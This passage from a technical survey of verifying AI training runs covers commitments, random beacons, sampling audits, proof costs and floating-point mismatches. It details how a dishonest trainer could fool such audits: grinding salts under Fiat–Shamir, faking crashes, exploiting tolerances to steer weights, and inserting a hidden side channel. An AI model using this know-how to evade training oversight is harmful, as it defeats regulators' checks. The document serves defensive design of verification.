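Peigné and colleagues restrict the verifier's choice by making it commit as well. Before training starts, the verifier picks a secret seed and publishes a commitment to it. The trainer then publishes commitments throughout the run, each linked to the previous one by a hash. When the run ends, the verifier signs the last link, which freezes the transcript, and only then reveals the seed. A fixed function turns the seed into the sample of step numbers, layers and matrix entries. The seed commitment is binding, so the verifier cannot swap the seed after seeing the transcript, and hiding, so the trainer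 cannot work out the sample during training. This audit seed must be separate from the seed for the data order, which the trainer needs from the start.

The verifier has to keep the seed secret throughout the run, which may last months, because anyone who steals it knows the whole sample. Hashing the seed together with a random number that appears only after the freeze would make a stolen seed useless.

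### A public beacon

A beacon is a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, which nobody can predict but anyone can look up afterwards. Xia and colleagues describe a protocol that uses drand, a network of servers that jointly produce such numbers. Before training, the provider and the auditor register which beacon they will use and the rule for picking the number. The provider seals its records, and the auditor confirms the time of the seal. The first drand number after that time is hashed together with the end of the provider's hash chain, and the result determines the sample. The prototype built by Xia and colleagues instead used random numbers that the auditor's software generated locally.

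*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) lists older procedures with the same structure. RFC 3797, a method for choosing committee members by lot, requires the organisers to publish the pool of candidates before the random inputs exist. Election auditors fix a list of ballots, then use a public seed to draw from it.

*OVIG* also allows the hash of a later blockchain block to determine the sample. This is convenient if the commitment is on the blockchain anyway, but whoever produces the block may be able to discard it if they don't like the resulting sample, at the loss of the block reward. With drand, a cheat would need enough of the servers to collude.

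Any outsider can repeat a beacon draw and get the same step numbers. This matters for a treaty, where several governments may have to accept one audit. They still need evidence that the trainer committed before the beacon published its number.

### A hash of the commitment

In the Fiat–Shamir method, the trainer hashes its own commitment and uses the result as the challenge, so no verifier or beacon is needed. The trainer cannot know the challenge before it has a commitment, and changing the commitment changes the challenge. Many zero-knowledge proof systems, including the kind that Peigné and colleagues plan to use, generate their internal challenges this way.

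Inside such a proof, the method is safe because each attempt to cheat has a negligible chance of success. A sample of training steps with a soundness error of 1% gives a cheating trainer a 1% chance per attempt, and the trainer can retry in private. Changing the salt, the random number hashed along with an entry of the transcript, produces a new Merkle root and therefore a new sample. The trainer can keep changing the salt until the sample contains no bad steps. This takes 100 tries on average, and 459 tries are enough with 99% probability.

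For a run of 10,000 steps, one try takes about 20 hashes. Most of them recompute the path from the changed entry to the root, and a few derive the step numbers. A hundred tries take about 2,000 hashes, which an ordinary computer finishes in milliseconds. The trainer then publishes a root that selects only steps that will pass, and the verifier finds no errors.

Banning the salt wouldn't help. A trainer that invented part of the transcript hopes never to open the invented entries, so it can fill them with any random string and change that string instead of the salt.

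The trainer can also use the retries to skip more work. A trainer who skips half the steps has a 1 in 2^44 chance of passing 44 random checks, or about one in 18 trillion. That is hopeless against a live verifier, but under Fiat–Shamir the trainer can keep retrying. At roughly ten billion hashes per second, one fast graphics processor would need about ten hours for 18 trillion tries of 20 hashes each.

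The verifier can respond by requesting a sample large enough to make retrying infeasible. Cryptographers often consider 2^80 or more tries infeasible. For a soundness error of 2^−80, the sampling formula gives k = 80·ln 2 / −ln(1 − f). At f = 30%, this is 55.45/0.3567, which rounds up to 156 steps.

| Bad fraction f | Checks for an error of 1% | For 2^−80 | For 2^−128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 156 | 249 |
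| 10% | 44 | 527 | 843 |
| 1% | 459 | 5,518 | 8,828 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 55,425 | 88,679 |

Reducing the error from 1% to 2^−80 takes twelve times as many proofs. In a run of only 10,000 steps, the exact number for f = 1% is about 4,240, which is lower than the table's 5,518 but still more than 40% of the run. An error of 2^−80 also leaves little margin against a developer with a very large cluster. At one hash per try, 100,000 fast processors would take about 38 years to make 2^80 tries, and a lucky developer would succeed sooner.

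When the sample is small, the challenge must therefore come from a source other than the trainer. Peigné and colleagues state this condition for their own sample sizes, which assume that the auditor draws the steps after the trainer commits and that the trainer cannot retry.

### Retrying against a beacon

A beacon alone does not stop retries. A trainer that can submit a new root whenever it dislikes the sample still needs the same 100 tries on average. Quicknet, the drand service that Xia and colleagues specify, publishes a number every three seconds, so 100 tries would take about five minutes.

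Timestamps alone don't solve the problem either. A trainer could prepare 100 roots that differ only in their salts, combine them in one Merkle tree and have that tree timestamped. After the beacon publishes its number, the trainer computes the sample for each root and shows the verifier only a root whose sample contains no bad step. The timestamp is genuine, and the verifier never learns about the other 99 roots. If each root has a 1% chance of producing such a sample, the trainer succeeds 63% of the time.

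A cheating trainer benefits from delay only if it can choose among beacon numbers it has already seen. A rule such as "the first number after the seal" removes that choice if someone other than the trainer records the time of the seal. A trainer that records the time itself can wait for the number, search for a matching root and backdate that root.

The remedy is for the trainer to register each run before it begins and for the verifier to accept only one root per run. A cheating trainer then has to register a new run for every retry. If the verifier also issues a fresh seed for the starting weights and data order each time, the trainer can't reuse the old transcript. A trainer who skips 10% of the steps and has a 1% chance of passing would then need about 100 attempts, each using 90% of the compute of an honest run. That is about 90 honest runs' worth of compute to save 10% of one run. The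 register has to cover all companies under the same ownership, or the trainer could register each attempt under a different company.

A deposit puts a price on retries where registration is cheap. If each attempt passes with probability δ, the trainer fails (1 − δ)/δ times on average before it succeeds. With a gain of G from passing, retrying stops paying when the deposit D for each attempt satisfies

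D > G·δ/(1 − δ)

For δ = 1% and a gain of $10 million, a deposit of about $101,000 is enough. To deter a trainer who forges a single step, the deposit would have to be hundreds of times the gain, like the penalty calculated earlier, but such a trainer would hardly ever need a second attempt.

### Challenges during the run or at the end

If the challenge comes at the end, the trainer must be able to produce the state at any step of the run. For a model with 405 billion weights and a run of 100,000 steps, saving the weights alone at every step would take 81 petabytes, so the trainer has to rely on checkpoints.

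Peigné and colleagues also describe a version that divides the run into windows. Before each window starts, the verifier commits to a seed, or the two sides fix a rule for using a beacon. When the window closes, a public certificate freezes its transcript and sets the deadlines. The seed or beacon number then determines the sample, and the trainer must deliver the proofs before deleting the data they depend on. The trainer can delete everything outside the sample as soon as it knows the challenge, so it stores at most about one window of states plus the sampled steps. They caution that their security bound covers the single draw at the end and that the windowed version would need its own analysis.

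Each window needs its own seed, because opening a shared one would reveal the later samples. Each window also needs its own quota of checks, to avoid the weakness of SciCheck's fixed total. Liu and Sharma instead give every update the same chance of being replayed.

Checking a fixed number of steps in each window can even improve detection. Suppose a run has ten equal windows with four checks each, and the trainer fakes every step in one window. The verifier is certain to catch it, whereas 40 checks spread at random over the whole run would miss the fake window 1.5% of the time. If the bad steps are spread evenly over the windows, the two methods detect them about equally well.

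Challenges during the run can also expose a forbidden run before the model is finished, and they let the verifier add checks if something looks odd. But the trainer learns after each window whether its cheating there succeeded. If it forged a step in the first window and passed, it can no longer be caught for that step, because the evidence is gone. If the verifier instead draws the sample at the end of the run, the trainer can still be caught in the audit and in any repeat audit.

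### Aborted runs, crashes and rollbacks

Windows also give the trainer another way to retry. If the challenge selects a bad step, the trainer could report a crash, return to the last checkpoint and submit the window again. With five checks per window and 10% bad steps, each attempt passes 59% of the time, so the trainer would rarely need to fake more than a few crashes. Peigné and colleagues therefore treat a missing answer, a late proof or an abort after the challenge as a failed audit, and the verifier never draws a replacement sample.

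A crash before the challenge is harmless because the trainer has learned nothing about which steps will be sampled. The trainer restarts from its last checkpoint. If its hardware is deterministic, the recomputed states have the same hashes as before, so the crash does not change the transcript.

Rollbacks are harder to handle. The trainer deliberately abandons some steps, for instance when the model's error suddenly jumps, and continues from an earlier state with different batches, so the new branch contradicts steps already in the transcript. A workable rule would be to record the rollback as its own entry, keep the abandoned steps in the transcript, and let the verifier challenge them like any others. The trainer would have to declare the rollback before the challenge for that window. The abandoned steps should also count towards a compute threshold, since the trainer did run them.

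The same goes for a run that the trainer abandons. A trainer who stops before any challenge hasn't gained a second draw, but the register should still show the attempt and the computation it used.

### When an honest trainer can't answer

An honest trainer who has lost a challenged state can recompute it from the checkpoint before it. If that checkpoint is damaged, the trainer can use an earlier one or, in the worst case, start again from the agreed initial weights. This takes longer but requires only the data, seeds, software and suitable hardware. The deadline for the proofs should leave time for this recomputation.

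Recomputing doesn't help if the original step contained a hardware error. Processors occasionally produce a wrong value without reporting a fault. The re-run then gives the correct value, whose hash doesn't match the commitment. Keeping the wrong state wouldn't help either, because it doesn't follow from the state before it. Peigné and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each error spoils one step in a run of 100,000, between 0.1% and 1% of an honest trainer's steps are bad. The trainer would have a 4% to 36% chance of failing an audit of 44 steps, and at least a 63% chance of failing an audit of 1,000 steps.

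The verifier can't simply excuse steps that the trainer calls lost or damaged, because a cheat would lose exactly the bad ones. It could agree in advance to tolerate one failure per audit. The chance that a cheat passes is then

(1 − f)^k + k·f·(1 − f)^(k−1)

At f = 10% and k = 44, tolerating one failed check raises a cheating trainer's chance of passing from 1% to 5.7%, and the verifier needs 64 checks to bring it back below 1%. An honest trainer with 0.1% damaged steps would fail this 64-check audit only 0.2% of the time. However, a trainer who forges a single step would never fail, even if the verifier checked that step. Peigné and colleagues list distinguishing hardware errors from deliberate changes as an open problem, since a cheating trainer could make its changes look like random faults.

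## How much is saved over proving every step?

Proving a whole run and proving a sample both add work to the training itself. Let C be the cost of committing to one state, P the cost of proving one step, M the cost of merging that step's proof into a single proof of the run, and R the cost of re-running the training from a checkpoint to reach a challenged step. For N steps and k challenges, the trainer's extra cost is

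full proof = N·(C + P + M)

sampled proof = N·C + k·(P + R)

If proving a step takes far more compute than the other three items, the saving is a factor of about N/k. Since k hardly depends on N, the saving is largest for long runs. The table shows the saving when the verifier wants a 99% chance of catching skipped work.

| Steps in the run | If 10% of the steps are bad | If 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
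| 1,000 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 227 times | 22 times |
| 100,000 | 2,273 times | 218 times |
| 1,000,000 | 22,727 times | 2,179 times |

### Why proving a step is slow

Several recent systems prove a step with the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a large sum without adding it up. This suits neural networks because every entry in a matrix product is a sum.

Suppose the trainer claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y adds up to 14 over the four points where x and y are 0 or 1. It sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 5 + 4x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 9 = 14 and picks a random x, say 10. The trainer has to show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) equals g(10) = 45, so it sends h(y) = f(10, y) = 21 + 3y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 21 + 24 = 45, picks a random y, say 7, and checks that h(7) = 42 equals f(10, 7) = 42. A trainer who claimed 15 would have to send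 a wrong g to pass the first check, and a wrong g can agree with the right one at most at one value of x.

A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds instead of two. The verifier does very little work in each round, but the trainer has to process all the remaining terms. In a real proof f is hidden, so the trainer opens a commitment to f to show the value of f at the final point.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proving takes so much longer than training. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

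### Measured costs

VeriML's timings date from 2019. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) proves the training of image classifiers. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses graphics processors to speed up proofs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves the fine-tuning of language models. Akgül and colleagues also prove fine-tuning.

| System | Setup | Time to prove one step |
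|---|---|---|
| VeriML, 2019 | Network with about 100,000 weights, batch of 32, desktop with a Xeon processor | 12.0 s |
| zkDL, 2023 | 8-layer network with 10 million weights, batch of 64, graphics processor | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11 image network with 10 million weights, batch of 16 | About 15 min |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Adapter for a language model with 13 billion weights, one A100 graphics processor | 249 s |
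| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | Small adapter, 2,048 tokens, two to four 80-gigabyte graphics processors | 16.8 s |

#### VeriML: secrecy at the price of time

For VeriML's network, Zhao and colleagues measured 475 milliseconds to run a step and 989 milliseconds to verify its proof. A client allowed to see the weights could therefore re-run a challenged step in about half the time it takes to check the proof. The proof keeps the weights secret, but it doesn't save the client time on that step. With a batch of 128, however, verifying the proof is slightly faster than running the step, at 1,231 milliseconds against 1,523.

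The client saves time overall only because it checks so few steps. Generating the keys takes 25.4 seconds once, and verifying 14 proofs takes another 14 seconds, which together is as long as running 83 steps. The server needs about 168 seconds to produce the 14 proofs and 166 seconds to recompute the states from checkpoints 50 steps apart. Those two tasks together take as long as running about 700 steps.

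These break-even points are optimistic. The 475 milliseconds is the time to run the step in the software that builds the circuit, which was used because ordinary machine-learning packages don't use compatible arithmetic. An ordinary package would probably need about a millisecond for such a small network, so the client would break even only after about 39,000 steps, or 21 passes through the MNIST dataset.

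#### Kaizen: one proof for the whole run

Kaizen proves each step with a sumcheck-based system and then merges the proofs recursively. Each proof after the first also shows that the trainer had a valid proof for the previous step, so the verifier only has to check the latest one. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that this proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. Proving is 24 times faster than with a general-purpose recursive system, and the memory overhead is 27 times lower.

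Allen and colleagues consider this kind of merging essential for proving anything beyond toy workloads. The revised Kaizen paper also tests merging the proofs in a tree, which should make it easier to split the work among many machines.

#### zkDL: stacking similar calculations

zkDL saves work by proving many similar calculations together. The difficulty is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and doesn't consist of additions or multiplications. The trainer commits to the sign and absolute value of each input, and the proof uses these to check the ReLU. This breaks the network into separate pieces that all have the same structure. Sun and colleagues stack the pieces from different layers and training steps and run one sumcheck over the whole stack.

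For a stack of N pieces, the sumcheck part of the proof grows with the logarithm of N instead of with N. The trainer still has to process every number in the stack, so proving all steps takes far more work than proving a few. The pieces don't have to come from consecutive steps, so a trainer could also stack the challenged steps of a sampled proof, but would still have to link each step to its place in the transcript.

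zkDL and Kaizen both handle 10 million weights, yet their times differ by a factor of about 900. Much of this may have nothing to do with the quality of the proof systems. A convolutional network such as VGG-11 uses each weight at many places in an image, so it needs more computation per weight than a fully connected network. The hardware may also differ, and Kaizen spends extra work on keeping the final proof short.

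#### VeriLoRA: adapter weights only

VeriLoRA covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the weights of a finished model unchanged and trains a small adapter beside them. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter might consist of two narrow matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. Together, these would have about 164,000 weights, compared with 26 million in the original matrix. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter's update. The base model's 13 billion weights stay fixed, so there are no updates to them to prove.

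Proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. In their own tests, Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds to prove a step of the 13-billion-weight model on a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Verification is also slow, taking 14% to 31% as long as proving. At 249 seconds per proof, one processor would need 32 hours to produce the proofs for 459 challenges, and the verifier would need roughly 4 to 10 hours to check them.

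Faster hardware would help, but no single operation takes up most of the proving time. Lookups, which check functions such as exponentials against a table of correct values, account for 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's proving time. Even if they took no time, proving would be at most 1.6 times faster. Sampling reduces the number of proofs, so it saves time on every operation.

#### Short fine-tuning runs

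Akgül and colleagues need 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice as large. Their certificate for 10,000 steps is 2.6 megabytes, and a laptop can check the 4.1-megabyte final proof in 181 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues list the size of their base model as not reported, so their times can't be compared directly with VeriLoRA's.

At 16.8 seconds per step, proving every step of a 2,000-step fine-tuning run would take about nine hours, plus merging time. Sampling would reduce this to about two hours if the verifier wanted to catch a trainer who skipped 1% of the work. For a run this short, the full proof is probably worth the extra seven hours.

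### A run of 100,000 steps at Kaizen's rate

With a batch size of 16, a run of 100,000 steps processes 1.6 million images, or 32 passes through a dataset of 50,000. A modern graphics processor could probably complete this run in less than an hour for a network the size of VGG-11.

At 15 minutes per step, a full proof takes 25,000 hours, or about 2.9 years on one machine. Proving a sample of 459 steps takes 115 hours, or just under five days. Re-running the training to recover the challenged states adds less than an hour.

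The 459 proofs don't depend on each other, so the trainer could run them on 459 machines and finish in 15 minutes. With 1,000 machines, the full proof would take 25 hours plus any time lost in merging. The total amount of computation stays the same however it is divided, so at an assumed price of one dollar per machine-hour, the full proof costs $25,000 and the sample $115.

### When committing costs more than proving

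This example leaves out the cost of committing to every state. Committing becomes the larger part of a sampled proof when N·C is greater than k·P, or

C/P > k/N

With 459 challenges in 100,000 steps, this happens when committing to a state takes more than 0.46% of the time needed to prove a step. For Kaizen, that threshold is about four seconds.

An ordinary hash stays far below this limit. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 10 million 4-byte weights takes 0.04 seconds, so hashing the states of the entire run takes a little over an hour. But the proof of each challenged step has to include the hash calculation. With SHA-256, this covers 625,000 blocks for the state before the step and another 625,000 for the state after it.

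Polynomial commitments are easier to open inside a proof but take much longer to make. In a comparison of proof systems, Liang and colleagues list 218 seconds for committing to one Kaizen step and 882 seconds for proving it. If a sampled proof used the same commitments, the trainer would spend 252 days committing to the states and less than five days proving the sample. Committing to and proving every step would take 3.5 years, so the saving would fall from a factor of 218 to a factor of about five.

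The saving can't exceed 1 + (P + M)/C, however long the run is, because the trainer must commit to every state in both designs. For Kaizen's commitments, this limit is about five. The trainer would be better off using an ordinary hash, even if it made each challenged proof 50 times slower.

The problem gets worse with large models. Liang and colleagues found that polynomial commitments took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on an A100. For the billion-weight model in the earlier examples, one A100 would need about two minutes to commit to the weights after every two-second training step. It would need three times as long if it also had to commit to AdamW's running values.

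VeriLoRA avoids most of this work because it trains only a small adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. The trainer commits to the base model once, which takes up to 554 seconds. If the trainer updated all the weights, it would have to repeat that large commitment at every step. If each step took 554 seconds to commit and 249 seconds to prove, sampling would save less than a third of the work. The actual saving would be somewhat larger, because proving a step that updates every weight would take longer than 249 seconds.

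### What the extra work buys

A full proof leaves a negligible chance that cheating goes undetected, even if the trainer forges only one step. In the Kaizen example, the $115 sample would catch such a trainer only 0.46% of the time. Each additional percentage point takes 1,000 more proofs, which cost $250. The $25,000 for the full proof would be a lot to spend on checking a provider's bill, but it could be reasonable for ruling out a hidden change to a model that many people rely on.

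A full proof also doesn't depend on a random choice of steps, so anyone can check it years later from the commitments and the agreed rules. Someone checking an old sampled proof also needs evidence that the trainer committed before the challenge existed and did not discard earlier attempts. A trainer that proves each step during training can delete the old states as soon as it has merged their proofs, instead of keeping checkpoints for the verifier.

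Under either design, a trainer can still choose a convenient random seed if the agreement leaves that choice open. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained a reference model and 1,000 others with different seeds. By choosing among them, a trainer could push up to 13.4% of the confident predictions towards the opposite answer. The definition of "confident" is generous, covering any prediction with a probability of at most 45% or at least 55%.

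### Proving that the model is close to the best one

Tan and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to check the finished model instead of the training. Their method applies to convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point the gradient is zero. A common addition to the loss, (λ/2)·‖w‖², penalizes large weights and makes the bowl curve upwards at a rate of at least λ everywhere. The gradient therefore has to grow by at least λ for every unit of distance from the lowest point, which gives

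distance from the best model ≤ size of the gradient / λ

For the model with one weight, one example with x = 1 and y = 3, and λ = 1, the loss is ½(w − 3)² + ½w². Its gradient is 2w − 3, so the best weight is 1.5. At w = 1.6 the gradient is 0.2, so a trainer who delivers that weight can prove that it is within 0.2 of the best one. The true distance is 0.1. The trainer can prove the 0.2 bound without knowing the best weight, which matters because nobody can calculate that weight exactly in larger problems.

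The proof requires one gradient over the whole committed dataset, which takes about as much calculation as one pass of training, however many passes the trainer made. Compared with circuits for proving the whole training process, Tan and colleagues' circuits were up to 246 times smaller when they worked on single bits and up to five times smaller when they worked on whole numbers. Developers often train a language model on most of its data only once, so this approach would save little there even if the loss were convex.

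For a suitable model, the method protects against a forged step better than sampling does, because the proof limits how far the final weights can be from the best ones, whatever the trainer did during training. This also limits how much a backdoor could change the model's predictions. The seed attack fails too, because all acceptable models are close together.

But the proof doesn't show how many steps the trainer ran or how much computation it used. A provider could bill for steps it never ran, as long as the result was close enough.

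The main limitation is the kind of model the method suits. Tan and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and support vector machines, using five datasets. They cite research that recasts the training of some neural networks as a convex problem, including certain transformers (the type of network behind current language models). But in standard training of a large language model, the loss doesn't have a single lowest point, and developers usually stop long before the gradient reaches zero.

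### Proving a result of the released model

zkLLMPoT, the method of Liang and colleagues, works with large language models because it only proves how well the finished model scores on the auditor's text. Before the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor also chooses a measure and a range of acceptable scores.

The measure can be the ordinary loss, the difference in loss between two groups of people, or the model's performance on harmful requests. The auditor can also test a single document. An unusually low loss on it suggests that the model memorized it, which would be evidence that the document was in the training data.

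On text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They measured the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, using some estimates for the larger models, so a complete proof may take longer. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer does this only once per model.

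Although the proof leaves out the whole training process, it may be enough for a client who only cares about the model's quality. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, additional training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference that the proof could easily detect. But a provider could also pass by delivering a model that someone else trained.

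A regulator gets much less from such a proof. Secretly training a model for longer usually lowers its loss, which makes a test of minimum quality easier to pass. The regulator could also reject scores that look too good for the declared amount of training, but better data or a better method could produce the same scores. A model with a backdoor would also pass, unless the test text happened to contain the trigger.

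## What if the GPU and the proof compute differently?

Even an honest trainer can fail a sampled proof, because GPUs and proof systems use different arithmetic. A GPU rounds after nearly every operation because its floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. A proof system works in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p. Arithmetic in the field wraps around at p and involves no rounding.

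Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a finite field, the same numbers can be written in tenths as 1,000, 4 and 4, which add up to 1,008 in any order.

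If the trainer commits to the GPU's result of 100 and the proof computes 100.8, the step fails verification even though the trainer did nothing wrong. One training step of a large model contains trillions of additions, so practically every honest step would fail. The trainer can avoid this by training in the proof's arithmetic. Otherwise, the verifier has to accept small differences, or the proof has to reproduce the GPU's rounding.

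### Training in the proof's arithmetic

VeriML uses fixed-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits after the point. Zhao and colleagues multiply every number by 2^l and store the result as a whole number. In a decimal version with two digits, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.30 becomes 30. Their product, 3,750, stands for 0.3750, so the scale has grown from 100 to 10,000. A weight carries one factor of 2^l, but computing its gradient involves multiplying two inputs and a weight, so the gradient carries three. The circuit has to bring all terms to the same scale before adding them. After the step, the trainer cuts the result back to l digits.

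Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, so an honest step always passes. But the trainer has to use whole-number arithmetic at every step of the run, and sampling doesn't reduce the extra computing time. VeriML's software was probably several hundred times slower than an ordinary package. Optimized code would be much faster, but the fastest parts of an AI chip handle only short number formats.

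The evidence on accuracy comes from small models. zkMLaaS lost 1% to 4% in accuracy, but both it and VeriML also approximate some functions, so their losses are weak evidence of the effect of fixed-point numbers alone. zkDL also converts its numbers to finite-field integers, but it proves ReLU exactly instead of replacing it with a polynomial.

Small gradients are a particular problem for fixed-point training. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest positive number is about 0.000015, so a gradient of 0.000001 becomes zero. BF16 represents that gradient with the same relative precision as a large one. The trainer can add more digits, but the numbers must stay below p. Peigné and colleagues plan to use a field with p close to 2^31, and the product of two 16-bit numbers can already fill that range.

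A trainer also can't convert a finished BF16 run to fixed-point numbers afterwards, because the converted steps wouldn't follow the fixed-point rule exactly.

### Accepting small differences

The trainer could instead train normally, and the circuit could accept a step if every new weight is within a tolerance δ of the value it computes. The circuit can make this comparison because it works with the full states, not just their hashes.

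A cheating trainer can use the tolerance to push a weight in the same direction at every step. Let D(t) be the resulting difference from an honest run, and suppose that each step multiplies an existing difference by a. Then

D(t+1) = a·D(t) + δ

Starting from zero, the difference after N steps is

D(N) = δ·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(N−1))

For δ = 0.000001 and 10,000 steps, this gives:

| Effect of a step on an existing difference | a | Final difference |
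|---|---|---|
| Halves it, as in the ten-step example | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| Shrinks it by 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 0.01 |
| Increases it by 0.1% | 1.001 | 21.9 |

Honest rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. For a = 1, they would typically add up to less than 0.0001.

A large model has many weights that affect each other, so no single value of a describes it. But the case a = 1 shows how a trainer could aim for a chosen model. To move a weight by M over N steps, the trainer adds M/N at each step. Over 100,000 steps with the same tolerance, it can move every weight by up to 0.1 in either direction, enough to replace a weight of 0.03 with any other value of similar size. Every step is within the tolerance, so the bad fraction f is zero, and even a proof of the whole run would pass.

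If the tolerance is as large as a normal update, the trainer can also skip the work and record unchanged weights. In BF16, rounding alone can change a weight of about 0.03 by 0.00006, so a tolerance that allows for this rounding would let the trainer cancel more than half of an update of 0.0001. Keeping the weights in 32 bits makes this error much smaller, but the gradients still contain rounding errors.

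#### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Errors can also build up within a single step if the proof allows a small error in each layer. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows how a dishonest prover can exploit this when proving a model's answers. The prover adds a few units to a ReLU network as a side channel. These units are always 0 in an exact computation, so the network gives the same answers as before and passes the same tests.

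In an example with 20 layers and a tolerance of 0.001, the cheat records 0.001 instead of 0 in the first layer. The next 18 layers each double this value, bringing it to about 262. The last layer multiplies it by about 0.15, which moves the output by 40. That is enough to turn any answer into any other if outputs range from −20 to 20. None of these weights is unusually large.

The result concerns inference, but a wrong output during training would also produce a wrong gradient. The trainer would first have to get the side channel into the weights. An agreed random start makes this difficult, though a single forged step could insert it.

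### Reproducing the GPU's rounding

Peigné and colleagues want to prove the arithmetic the GPU actually performs. Their circuit splits each floating-point number into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (its significant digits). These are whole numbers, so a finite field can represent them.

The circuit can then check rounding using only whole numbers. To multiply 12.3 by 456 with three significant digits, it multiplies the mantissas 123 and 456 to get 56,088. The trainer supplies the rounded mantissa, 561, and the remainder, −12. The circuit checks that 56,088 = 561 × 100 − 12 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 50, which shows that 561 is the nearest three-digit mantissa.

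The main building block is a multiply-accumulate circuit, which multiplies two BF16 numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit running total. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the multiplication takes 30 to 50 constraints and the addition another 40 to 60, because the circuit has to line up the exponents, add the mantissas and round the result. Their calculations use a total of about 90. They estimated this from the design rather than measuring it, and they give a range of 50 to 150. By comparison, multiplying two whole numbers in VeriML takes one constraint.

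The circuit also has to add numbers in the same order as the GPU. The trainer therefore commits to a specification that includes the order of additions, the type of chip and the software versions. In the opening example, the specified order would be left to right, and the circuit would compute 100. The GPU must follow that order every time, which its standard settings don't guarantee.

Chips differ in how they group additions, how they round and how they treat extremely small numbers, so each type of chip currently needs its own hand-built circuit. If a circuit gets one of these details wrong, honestly computed training steps fail verification. Peigné and colleagues leave open whether software could generate the circuits from a short description of the chip, and how many tests it would take to confirm that a circuit matches its chip.

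Activation functions are easier to reproduce. A BF16 number has 16 bits, so it can take only 65,536 values. A table can list the GPU's output for every possible input, and the proof shows that the recorded input-output pair is in the table. This takes about 15 constraints per value and needs no polynomial approximation. A table for 32-bit inputs would have 4.3 billion entries, so exponentials, logarithms, divisions and square roots in that format need circuits of 200 to 250 constraints each.

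According to Peigné and colleagues, nobody has yet proved backpropagation for a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic. They consider this the riskiest part of their plan.

### Freivalds' check

Checking every multiplication this way would take far too many constraints. One matrix product in an attention layer of Llama 3.1 405B is between a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix and a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. It takes about 550 billion multiply-accumulates, and checking them all would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints.

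With exact numbers, a proof can use Freivalds' check, the random-vector test that VeriML applies to matrix products. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 3), and the proof compares two results:

A·(B·r) = A·(23, 31) = (85, 193)

C·r = (85, 193)

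If the trainer had claimed 23 instead of 22, the first entry of C·r would be 88 and the check would fail. A wrong C passes a random check with probability at most 1/p.

The check saves work because multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each entry of the matrix only once. For the Llama example, the check's three matrix-vector products need about 336 million multiplications, roughly 1,600 times fewer than the full matrix product.

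Rounding breaks the check because the two sides add different numbers in a different order. Let A be the single row (1, 1, 1) and B the column (100, 0.4, 0.4). Rounding each sum to three significant digits, the GPU computes C = 100. For r = 3, C·r is 300. On the other side, B·r is (300, 1.2, 1.2), and adding these from left to right with the same rounding gives 301 and then 302. This doesn't match 300, so the check rejects a correct GPU result.

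Converting the floating-point numbers to exact whole numbers doesn't solve the problem. BF16 covers such a wide range that the whole numbers would be too large for the field, so the proof would have to split each one into many parts. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would make every operation take about 121 times as much work. The exact result would also differ from the rounded one. In this example, the exact sum is 100.8, which rounds to 101, but the GPU got 100 because it rounded after each addition. A proof of the GPU's result would still have to account for every rounding. Peigné and colleagues therefore check random entries of each matrix product instead.

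Freivalds' check would work if developers trained with 8-bit whole numbers and added the products in 32 bits. Current AI chips support this format at full speed. A 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 such products without overflowing, and the longest sums in Llama's forward pass have 53,248 products. But Peigné and colleagues note that no frontier developer currently trains a model entirely this way.

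### Approximate sum-check

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) might offer an easier way to handle rounded numbers. It modifies the sumcheck protocol so that, in every round, the verifier accepts values that agree within a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

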